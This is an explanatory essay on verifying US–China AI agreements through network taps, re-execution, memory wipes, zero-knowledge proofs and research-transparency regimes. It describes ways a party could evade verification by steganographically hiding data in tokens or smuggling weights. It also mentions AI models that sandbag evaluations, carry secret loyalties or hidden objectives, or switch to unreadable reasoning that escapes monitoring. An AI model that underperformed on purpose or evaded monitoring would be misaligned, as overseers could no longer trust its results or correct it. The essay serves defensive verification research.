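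The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A machine that kept only two significant digits would get 100 from (100 + 4) + 4 but 110 from 100 + (4 + 4). AI chips add many rounded numbers, and the order can depend on how many requests a chip handles at once. If the operator logs that number, along with the hardware, the software and how it divided the model among chips, the facility can repeat the sums in the same order. Cankaya has done this in software for a small model, Qwen3 4B, though without trying to make the program fast. DeepSeek has published software that makes the output of a frontier model repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact repetition therefore looks like a solvable engineering problem, provided developers accept some restrictions on how they run their models.

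### Costs and trials

Taps at the edge would be cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* prices them for Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI that cost about $9.3 billion. Even with a hundred times the expected traffic, the site would need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. That comes to $885,000, or just under 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost.

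An edge tap can stop the results of secret work from getting out unnoticed, but it does not directly prevent the work. Taps on the cables between the chips would give more direct evidence, because large training runs send huge amounts of data along them. Cankaya puts the upfront cost of internal taps at roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's cost, depending on where they go. That would be between $19 million and $140 million for Colossus 1. The taps would have to sample the traffic, because there is too much to record in full. Many chips in the same rack also communicate over copper wires, which are harder to split than optical fibre.

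The prover also has to store the records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could fill 1,260 petabytes in a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, again less than 1 per cent of the cost of the site, and the estimate assumes very wasteful storage. The archive would contain what users wrote and what the AI replied, so it would be dangerous even if the rival state never read it.

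These are paper estimates, and nobody has yet had to pay such costs. The parts are more mature than the whole system. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of programmable devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, and regulators rely on such records against traders who have reason to hide what they did. But the exchange's devices don't have to withstand a hostile government that owns the building they are in. The Oxford gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation, and its designers expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

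Engineers have begun to build parts of the system. On 28 July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published soon afterwards, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm with a commercial interest in this work, and the article reports no results from the pilot. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment attached to H100 servers. The team decides what to test and publishes its findings, including the failures. This is more likely to persuade a sceptical government than a demonstration in which everyone cooperates.

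### Taps as one of six layers

States would not have to rely on network taps alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways, including taps, to check large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Features built into chips | Chips log their own activity | Both sides must trust the suppliers |
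| 2. Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| 3. Analogue sensors | Meters on power and other signals test whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Somebody must make and install the sensors, and build trusted computers for the analysis |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
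| 5. Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| 6. National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues envisaged taps that both sides had vetted, but more recent designs don't need a device that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get round the first three layers until much more research and testing is done. The last three need little new technology, so states could start with them.

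If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and the layers were independent, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. In practice, some layers share weaknesses. Somebody has to install a tap or a sensor, so neither can reveal anything about a site nobody has found. Witnesses and spies are most useful for such sites, so they are worth keeping even if the hardware works perfectly.

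The layers also differ in how much power they give to whoever runs them. A passive tap only copies light and cannot interrupt anything. The Oxford gateway receives every message and sends it on, so someone who controlled it could cut off the data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement.

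### Telling training from permitted inference

Re-execution can prove that a record is true, but the computation it describes may still be forbidden. An honestly recorded step of a training run would pass the check just as a chatbot's answer would. An agreement that allowed inference but banned training would therefore need a way to tell the two apart, which is the main unsolved problem.

The simplest solution is a list of approved models and approved programs for running them. The sealed facility hashes the weights and the program, and looks for both hashes on the list. This check takes no judgement, and it would work well if the agreement froze the set of models. But developers constantly revise their software, so somebody would have to examine each new program before adding it to the list. Whoever did this would also gain a say over which AI the world could use.

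Computers in the facility that the verifier trusts can read the program, but they may not be able to tell what it does, because its author may have disguised it or used a training method that the inspectors have never seen. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a perfect test of what a program does that works for every possible program. States could allow only programs written in a restricted form that is simple enough to analyse, or they could use an imperfect test and accept some false alarms.

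Cankaya suggests using AI as the inspector. In one demonstration, Hausenloy and Li gave a Claude model measurements of power, memory use and temperature, and it judged whether a job was training or inference. Such measurements are weak evidence when a government owns the chips, because it can influence the readings. An inspector inside the sealed facility would have better evidence, including the program and its inputs. Another design lets an AI auditor read private files but return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which reveals at most two bits. It isn't known how well such inspectors would resist attempts to deceive them.

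Even inspectors who could read every program perfectly would need a definition of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and its developers use the scores to adjust its weights. The attempts are inference. An approved model could produce them at a monitored site while a smaller, hidden site adjusted the weights, and the monitored site's records would all pass inspection. An agreement would have to say whether producing training material counted as training, and inspectors would have to judge what the outputs were for.

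States could instead make training impractical without reading what the chips compute. When a model trains across many racks of chips, the racks have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take 28 hours to send, whereas a rack that answers questions in text may need only a few megabytes a second. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining one. Services that handle video would need a higher limit, which would also make cheating easier. Developers can compress updates and exchange them less often, but nobody knows how well that would work for the largest models at such low speeds.

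The limit only has to slow illicit training enough to make the monitored sites about as useful to a cheat as hidden ones. If a state could hide 0.1 per cent of the world's compute, that would take a thousandfold slowdown. At the AI Futures Project's median estimate of 0.75 per cent, a slowdown of about 130 times would be enough. Beyond that point, inspectors would do better to look for hidden chips.

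Even with speed limits, a rack could still learn by itself and build up changes over many days. To prevent this, inspectors could require the operator to erase each rack's memory regularly and reload only approved weights. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests of a way to prove that the erasure happened. The verifier sends a short starting number, from which the prover computes enough data to fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. One of the processors Amodo tested could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but reconstructing a missing entry would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers correctly in time must therefore have stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else.

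Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Doing this once a day would take up about 3 per cent of the tray's working time. Disks are far slower to wipe. The drive Amodo tested averaged less than 5 per cent of its advertised speed and took about 95 minutes to fill one terabyte. Wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could therefore take about 24 hours, so a daily wipe would leave no time for useful work.

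Some storage would also escape wiping. Amodo thinks a minimal operating system could keep the part that nobody can wipe below one gibibyte, roughly a billion bytes. But drives also have spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, and by one reading of Amodo's figures this would leave more than 100 terabytes unwiped across a full rack, enough for a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model. Keeping the disks outside the monitored racks would remove both problems, though data centres would need a different layout.

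Speed limits and memory wipes reveal almost none of the prover's data to the verifier, but they show only that training would be slow. To learn more, the verifier has to rely on computers that read the prover's programs and its users' messages, even if those computers are in a sealed room. Zero-knowledge proofs, and rules that divide work into pieces too small for training, are attempts to avoid relying on these computers.

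## Proving compliance by cryptography

Cryptographers hope to replace the verifier's computers in the sealed facility with mathematical proofs. They aim for structured transparency, in which two parties agree on a question and the verifier learns the true answer and nothing else. The information barrier that Britain and Norway built for warheads did this with a detector and two lights. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes an equivalent for an AI treaty between the United States and China. One government would run agreed code on its private data and give the other a result it could verify without seeing the data.

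### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to prove it without revealing the colouring. The prover covers every country and lets the verifier choose one border. The prover uncovers the two countries on either side, and the verifier checks that their colours differ. The prover then swaps the colours at random (all the reds might become blue) and covers the map again, and the verifier chooses another border.

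If the prover is lying, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 20 borders, a liar has at most a 19/20 chance of passing each round, and at most about a 1 in 28,500 chance of passing 200 rounds. The verifier learns nothing about the colouring, because after each swap it sees only two different colours picked at random.

This is a zero-knowledge proof. Any claim that a computer could check, given the right secret information, can in principle be turned into such a puzzle. In modern versions, commitments replace the covers and the random choices are derived from a hash of those commitments, so the prover can send the whole proof as one file. The proof should also be succinct, which *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines as growing more slowly than the computation being proved. Checking the proof then takes much less computation than redoing the work.

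For an AI system the claim would be:

*I know weights W such that hash(W) = C, and running program F with weights W on prompt x gives reply y.*

C is the fingerprint of an approved model. The verifier sees C and F but not W. Existing systems usually hide the weights and leave the model's architecture visible. They tend to assume that the verifier is the customer, who already knows the prompt and the reply. A rival state must not see either, so the prover would also have to keep the prompt x and the reply y secret while proving that they match the hashes from the network tap. The tap is needed in any case, because a proof that chips did one computation doesn't show that they did nothing else.

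*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs handle a neural network. Most of the network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds of challenge and reply, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For operations that are awkward to write as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

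Producing the proof is slow because it requires exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips are built for fast, rough arithmetic. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a model with 7 billion parameters, this took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the software had to process the model one layer at a time.

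### The dispute over cost

The AI Futures Project left zero-knowledge proofs out of the main design of Plan A because they seemed too expensive. In the summer of 2026, a test on very small models appeared to confirm this. Proving that a token came from a committed model took more than a million times as long as computing the token. But the person who ran the test, a self-described non-expert, concluded that the cost might be acceptable. The prover doesn't have to prove everything, only the tokens that the verifier picks afterwards. If a data centre sets aside 0.1 per cent of its compute for proofs, then

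share of tokens checked = 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = one in a billion.

A state that faked a billion tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, according to the sampling formula used for re-execution. A token carries about two bytes, so the state could smuggle out only a few gigabytes before it should expect to be caught.

Cryptographers objected that each token depends on all the text before it, so the prover might have to prove every earlier token as well. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, each check would take about 10,000 times as much work, and the verifier could check only one token in 10^13. For a fleet that answered 17 billion requests a day with 600 tokens each, that is about one token a day.

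The estimate's author replied that the proof could cover a single step. A model stores a block of numbers, called keys and values, for each token it reads or writes, and uses these blocks to produce the next token. If the prover committed to every block, a proof could take the earlier ones as given. But working this out showed that the original estimate was wrong, because a false step could hide data in its block as well as in its token. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, a block is roughly 30 kilobytes, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes.

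The author still thought this tolerable. That seems right for a very large training run. Developers of a 72-billion-parameter model compressed their training updates to 1/146 of full size. At that ratio, an update to a trillion-parameter model takes about 27 gigabytes, so 30 terabytes would hold about 1,100 updates. A thousand racks training together could send only about one each, which is far too few. But twenty racks could send 55 each, so a smaller project might make some progress before a check caught it.

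Newer systems avoid the choice between proving the whole context and trusting the stored blocks. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves an entire reply at once, so the context goes into the proof only once. It was tested on very small models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it had built with EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load.

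| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.5 | One A100 chip |
| DeepProve (2026) | 124 million | 2.9 | Ordinary server |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 chip |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which 17 billion are active for each token | 110 | One H100 chip and 24 processor cores |

The rows differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but proving is clearly getting faster. FlashProve needs about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time per active parameter and token, based on the figures in *Sable* (2026), partly because it ran on a faster chip. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate, that would take nine seconds. Proving may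 well keep getting faster, since Anthropic credits its own model, Claude, with finding the improvements, according to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*.

At a hundredfold overhead, the same 0.1 per cent of compute would let the verifier check one request in 100,000. The fleet with 17 billion requests a day would produce 170,000 proofs. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor, so the verifier would receive about 3 terabytes a day and need about 34 of these processors. A state that faked 100,000 replies of 1,000 tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught and would smuggle out little more than 200 megabytes. On these numbers, the resources required are no longer a good reason to dismiss the method.

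### What could still go wrong with the proofs

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and real conversations can be many times longer. Part of the work grows with the square of the length, so the objection about long contexts still partly holds. The Israeli start-up Attestable says its system handles 16,000 tokens. But when noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examined the claim in August 2026, the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test.

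The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. FlashProve works on a version that uses whole numbers, while ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, points out that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A verifier could tolerate the mismatches, but then a cheat could hide a message by choosing between the two versions' tokens. In the summer's small-scale tests, a cheat could hide about 0.3 bits per token this way. Over 17 billion replies of 600 tokens, that comes to nearly 400 gigabytes a day, and no amount of sampling would catch it because every reply would pass. The treaty could require companies to serve the whole-number version. Otherwise the prover would have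 to prove the exact floating-point arithmetic, which took about ten times as long in the same tests.

Mistakes in the proof system itself are harder to rule out. To prove a computation, engineers translate it into equations, and if they leave one out, a false claim can satisfy the rest. For example, 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2. The equation 17 = 5q + r holds for q = 3 and r = 2, but it also holds for q = 2 and r = 7. Unless another rule requires r to be smaller than 5, the prover can "prove" that the answer is 2. Real proof systems have contained such gaps, and a proof that exploits one looks exactly like a valid proof.

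Anthropic's team guarded against this by using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that FlashProve's protocol is secure. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test. Yet Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and says people need to compare them by hand. Two rival states could each write a verifier from the same specification. That would expose errors in the code but not an equation missing from the specification, so both states would want their best cryptographers to attack the specification before they relied on it.

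A flaw would matter more if everyone used the same system. Attestable's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, hopes everyone who runs AI will use the company's technology, and the company wants governments to use it to prove things to one another, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. The maker of a system that everyone used would be well placed to learn of a flaw first, so states have good reason to insist on published code like FlashProve's.

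Cankaya's draft for MIRI treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative backup to re-execution. That ranking made sense when proving a computation took a million times as much computing as running it. It looks less justified now, at least for inference, because re-execution requires a room in which the verifier's computers read users' messages, while proofs don't require one.

### Proofs about training

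An agreement that permits some training needs proofs about training runs, which are harder to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and proceeds in steps that each depend on the one before. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

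Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think a different design could make this practical. The developer would commit to a training plan in advance, then commit to intermediate results during the run while devices monitored the traffic between machines. Zero-knowledge proofs would then show that the run followed the plan and stayed within agreed limits, and check the floating-point arithmetic the chips actually did. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a usable proof of concept would slow training by less than 10 per cent and is about three years away, though that date is more a target than a forecast because they also list 13 unsolved problems.

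Auditors could also check a finished model. In ZkAudit, a system the survey describes, the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from the data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data or weights. For example, they might ask how many documents in the data contain the genome of a listed virus, and receive only the number. This would give a rival state limited information about training data, which is what developers are least willing to disclose.

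### Dividing work into small compartments

All these methods need a rule that separates training from inference. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that it was unclear which constraints would stop a prover from passing off one kind of work as another. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that doesn't require understanding the program.

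The operator first freezes a model and the code that runs it, and commits to both. The work counts as compartmentalised if all the traffic can be split into pairs of an input x and an output y such that

- x is no larger than a fixed limit;
- y is no larger than a fixed limit;
- the frozen model and code can produce y from x within a fixed amount of compute.

Answering questions fits easily within these limits. Even a million-token prompt is only about 2 megabytes, and the computer needs nothing else from outside the frozen package to reproduce the reply.

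Training would not fit within the limits on an ordinary request. Suppose a cheat trains a model on a trillion tokens, between a thirtieth and a hundredth of what developers now use for pretraining. To reproduce the final weights from the frozen package, a computer would need all trillion tokens, which is about a million times the data in the largest ordinary request, and about a million times the compute. Dividing the run into steps as small as a normal request would not get around the limits, because each step also needs the weights left by the previous step and the training program's notes on how to adjust them. For a model like Kimi K3, these come to between 10 and 20 terabytes. They are not in the frozen package, so they count as input, and they exceed a 2-megabyte limit by a factor of 5 to 10 million. Compression would help the cheat, but it would have to shrink the input by a factor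 of at least about a million.

To check the rule, the verifier picks random outputs from those whose hashes were recorded at the tap. The prover loads the frozen package onto its own computer, feeds in the matching input, and must produce the right output in time. The verifier sees the sizes, the time taken and whether the hashes match, so it never has to read the content or bring a computer that could leak it. Both sides need to trust the device that computes the hashes, and the prover's computer must start each check with only the frozen package in its memory.

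Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass the check while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to defeat it. The arithmetic above makes that plausible, but outsiders have only begun to examine the proposal. The rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on how often operators may replace the frozen package, since each replacement could bring in weights trained elsewhere. The rule also would not stop a monitored site from producing training material for a hidden one, since each attempt at a task is a small, reproducible piece of inference.

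### Questions that cryptography leaves open

Even a perfect proof that every reply came from an approved model would not show that the model should have been approved. A model with a secret loyalty would pass every check if it got onto the approved list. Cankaya and colleagues state that their gateway supplies raw evidence of compute use, and they leave others to decide which uses to permit.

There are also mathematical limits on what can be proved this way. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can cover all computations that rely on something outside the computer, such as human judgement, a physical experiment or the web. The result holds in a standard idealised model of hash functions, even if the prover and verifier may run for much longer than the computation itself. The limit does not apply if the outside source signs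 its answers cryptographically. For example, a panel of biologists could sign its verdict on each of a model's answers about dangerous viruses, and the developer could then prove the total score without revealing the answers, although the other side would have to trust the panel.

Proofs can stop developers from lying about test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, attach a proof to a model's score so that outsiders can verify it. The auditor should choose the tests, because a developer that chose them could still publish only the flattering results. Neither measure helps if a dangerous model does badly on purpose. It would look weak, and the proof would confirm only that it gave those poor answers. A proof of how much compute went into training would at least let auditors compare the score with the compute.

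Another difficulty is keeping the test itself private so that developers can't train a model to pass it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the test in a sealed-off part of a processor, which hides the questions from the developer and the model from the auditor. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides have to trust the processor's maker, and China has little reason to trust an American one.

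With either method, outsiders would see a score but could not tell whether the questions were good. The test might be too easy or omit the most important ability, and whoever wrote it would have great influence over which models the world could use. Evaluators could publish a hash of each test before using it and release the questions after retiring it, so that scientists could judge it later. They could never release questions about building weapons, but each country's legislature could appoint specialists to read those in confidence, so that the governments signing the agreement would not be the only judges of their own tests.

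## How much of AI research to publish

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it has kept the rules without revealing its methods. Kokotajlo's group would rather have the company publish its methods. The group's transparency supplement to Plan A compares four regimes for AI research, from publishing nearly all of it to banning large-scale research, and recommends publishing.

The group sets some conditions for any regime. The United States and China must be able to verify the deal without trusting each other. Model weights must be secure even against government spies, because stolen weights would speed up covert projects and help people who want to misuse AI. Customers must also keep access to the best models, since people learn more about a model by using it than by reading its test results.

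### Four regimes

The percentages in the table are the group's estimates of how much algorithmic progress would reach covert projects.

| Regime | What leaves the research site | Who can read it | What a covert project gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Algorithms, code and results; finished weights, under guard | Everyone, apart from the weights | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports; researchers going home; finished weights | The public reads the reports; governments can question the researchers | About 47% |
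| Algorithmic security | Finished weights only | Nobody outside | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing, as there is no large-scale research | Nobody | No new methods, but everyone else stands still |

Under filtered transparency, researchers and their computers sit inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Any information may enter. The auditors report on what the newest models can do and whether the designs look safe, and both governments approve a redacted version of the report for release. Most leaks would come from people, because a researcher who goes home can describe a new method from memory. The group thinks most methods would reach the researchers' governments this way.

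Algorithmic security would stop this by keeping researchers and auditors on the site and cutting them off from the outside. They couldn't even send out reports, because someone could hide model weights in the wording. Governments could no longer oversee the research themselves, so they would have to trust the auditors they had sent in. If those auditors misjudged a dangerous project, nobody else would know enough to correct them.

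The shutdown resembles MIRI's draft treaty. Governments could enforce it with chip declarations and physical inspections, without needing to see anyone's code. In the scenario, it lasts about six months in 2029. A covert project would have no new discoveries to steal, but it could gain ground on everyone else. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan, Kokotajlo gives the example of a state with 100,000 hidden chips. The chips would give the state little advantage under Plan A, but perhaps a large one under a shutdown, if the project kept improving its algorithms for a decade while negotiators argued about how to restart.

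### What the leak estimates rest on

The group calls its percentages very rough and would like security experts to replace them. They depend mainly on what algorithmic progress consists of. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. A better algorithm may fit on a page, but better data may mean a huge library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which nobody could memorise and which the companies would not have to publish in full. Other improvements work only on a particular chip design, or only at a scale that a covert project can't reach. So some progress would not spread even if nearly all research were public, and the group wants regulators to steer companies towards the kinds that are hard to transfer.

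Suppose that the monitored companies make training ten times as efficient over several years, and that each percentage is a share of that gain on a logarithmic scale. A covert project would then become 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times as efficient under total transparency, about 3 times under filtered transparency, and about 1.4 times under algorithmic security. Confining the researchers therefore makes more difference than withholding their papers.

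Even at 4.7, the covert project would not catch up. In the scenario's branch where China cheats, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the monitored companies use roughly half of the world's 200 million for research. A reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in one, when nearly every discovery was public. The AI Futures Project replied that the companies would have about 200 times as much compute for research, and that compute drives much of the progress.

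That won't reassure MIRI, which worries about the absolute size of a hidden project. With methods 4.7 times as efficient, those 500,000 chips would do the work of about 2.3 million chips using the old methods.

### Research sites, databases and the outgoing limit

Total research transparency needs two kinds of data centre. Inference sites run only approved models. Anyone may send them any request, but nothing except verified answers may leave. Research sites are where companies train models and run experiments. Each is a campus containing several companies' data centres, which the companies still own and operate. American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices, make sure that the machines record what they do. The records go into two databases on the campus, and a third is open to the world:

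- The opaque internal database holds model weights, the values a model computes while it runs, some of the training data and some of the training settings. No human may look inside it.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people inside the boundary can read it directly.
- The transparent public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus.

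Anyone may request information from the transparent internal database, for instance by having an AI on the campus read the records and write a short report on a field of research. The reply is added to the public database. Outsiders can also buy computing time on the campus and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

To keep the weights in, the campus may send out only about one megabyte a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could still get out in

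10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Alexander, introducing the plan on Astral Codex Ten, wrote that stealing the weights would take decades. That would be true if a thief could use only a thousandth of the channel, because the theft would then take about 32 years instead of 12 days. With a tenth of the channel, it would take less than four months. The limit therefore protects the weights only if something forces the thief to hide them among innocent data.

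Publication is meant to make it harder to smuggle out model weights. Users bid for the campus's outgoing capacity in a continuous auction, and the campus copies everything it sends to a free public archive. A buyer who took the whole channel for 12 days to send unreadable data would be conspicuous. A thief who disguised the weights as research reports would have to fool everyone who downloaded them. But nobody has shown how much data a skilled thief could hide. One reader complained to the AI Futures Project that the plan estimates how much compute inspectors could verify but not how much secret data could pass through the monitored channels. The reader thought engineers could work out an upper bound, which seems worth doing before anyone relies on the limit on outgoing data.

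The limit does almost nothing to stop methods from leaking, and the group doesn't intend it to. At one megabyte a second, 86 gigabytes can leave every day, enough for about 29 million pages of text. Finished weights also have to reach the inference sites over a much faster channel, so a thief might do better to attack that channel or the sites themselves.

### A check on companies and governments

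Public training records would make it much harder to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. American and Chinese monitors would follow every step in the training of each frontier model, and anyone could compare the records with what the company said about it. Kokotajlo's group thinks this would almost eliminate the threat unless the two governments conspired to keep the same secret. Auditors without public records would be a weaker safeguard. If American companies all trained the same political bias into their models, American auditors might be too busy to notice or might share the bias, and Chinese auditors might not care.

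The opaque database weakens this argument because humans could not look at some of the training data. In the experiment by Marks and others, the teams that could search a model's training data found its hidden objective. Rival companies' AI systems could search the withheld data and report what they found, which would partly make up for the lack of human access without releasing the data.

Publication would also let outsiders challenge regulators. A government that wants expert advice on an unreleased model has to ask the developer's employees or rival companies. Rivals would gladly expose a competitor's recklessness, but they would still oppose rules that bound the whole industry. If the evidence were public, any scientist could analyse it, and a judge could tell whether a regulator had punished a company out of spite or for good reason. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who once worked for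 the UK government, objects that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Kokotajlo's group replies that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous work, and that anyone could inspect the evidence behind each ban.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes an evaluator's work without such access. Its writer had just run METR's study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish, so it could ask about dangers it already suspected but could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. For months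 only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material, and other experts who joined later raised many points the group had missed.

This is one person's experience, and auditors stationed inside a research site would see more than METR did. But they would also be a small group with little freedom to consult anyone, so filtered transparency would have some of the same faults. Total transparency would also make rules easier to enforce, because outsiders, especially competitors, could see when a company was breaking the spirit of a rule that had proved hard to word precisely.

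This might not restrain the Chinese government much. The group wants the public in both countries to see what regulators are doing and why, but Krier asks whether the group understands how the Chinese state works. Even if Chinese scientists could read the training records of every model in the country, they might not be able to criticise any of the models safely. Foreigners could, which would help a little.

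### Open algorithms in place of open weights

Publishing research under Plan A is also meant to let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says this would follow naturally from slower progress combined with open research. The plan forecasts roughly ten strong companies in three to six countries in 2035. The weakest might have only a quarter of the leader's compute, so using the same methods, it would need a year for a training run that took the leader three months. That would be close enough for customers and governments to turn to it if the leader abused its position.

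The plan would also remove one of today's checks on power, because the United States and China would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. People can run such a model on their own machines, where no company or government can switch it off or censor it, but they can also strip out its safeguards. Companies would instead have to publish the research behind their models. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. The newest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train in 2026, and if a model cost $10 billion in 2030, few companies would give it away. Nobody would search people's computers for existing models.

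Open weights and open algorithms help different people. A university with a few chips can run an open-weight model today. It could read the published recipe for a $10 billion model and rent time on a research site, but it couldn't make its own copy. Open algorithms would give independence to perhaps ten large companies, and their governments would regulate all of them. Krier calls it misleading to present this as more open than the status quo. He also argues that algorithms matter less than they used to, because companies have scaled up compute so quickly. That argument looks weaker since Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan also wrote that some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

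The ban may not be essential. When a critic called 1a3orn attacked it, Kokotajlo replied in the AI Futures Project exchange that Plan A would still work tolerably without it. Another reader warned that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought the defences built in the scenario in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. If he is right, governments could wait to see whether those defences work before they give up open weights.

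### Whether publication would speed up research

Some people who want to slow AI down would restrict the publication of AI research, contrary to Plan A. One of them, in an argument with the AI Futures Project, said that most progress in AI has come from researchers giving their discoveries away. For example, Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. The critic argued that the American government could restrict what experts publish about learning algorithms, as it has for decades with military radar and nuclear weapons. Under this proposal, only researchers with security clearance would learn about the algorithms, and disclosing them would be a serious crime. The United States and China would each keep officials and researchers in the other's laboratories at all times. The critic's main fear is that someone will publish an algorithm so efficient that it makes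 AI superhuman on modest hardware, because counting chips would then no longer help.

Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he would consider them if governments were willing and there were a way to limit the harm. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, asked what would happen if researchers discovered the efficient algorithm under the critic's own scheme. Both governments would know it, and each could run it without the other knowing. The critic conceded that this would very probably end in human extinction within three years, but defended secrecy as a way to delay the discovery. Secrecy could do that, and could also keep the algorithm from terrorists and small states for a while, but it would not restrain the two governments best able to hide a project.

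Kokotajlo's group also wants to slow algorithmic progress, mainly by regulation, and it expects publication to help because companies gain less from discoveries they have to share. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people monitor it. A company might get better results from a model that reasoned in numbers no human could read, and as long as research is secret, it has to worry that a rival will try this first. If research were public, the company would see a rival's attempt and would have to share any success of its own, so switching to such a model would mean losing the monitoring without gaining a lasting advantage.

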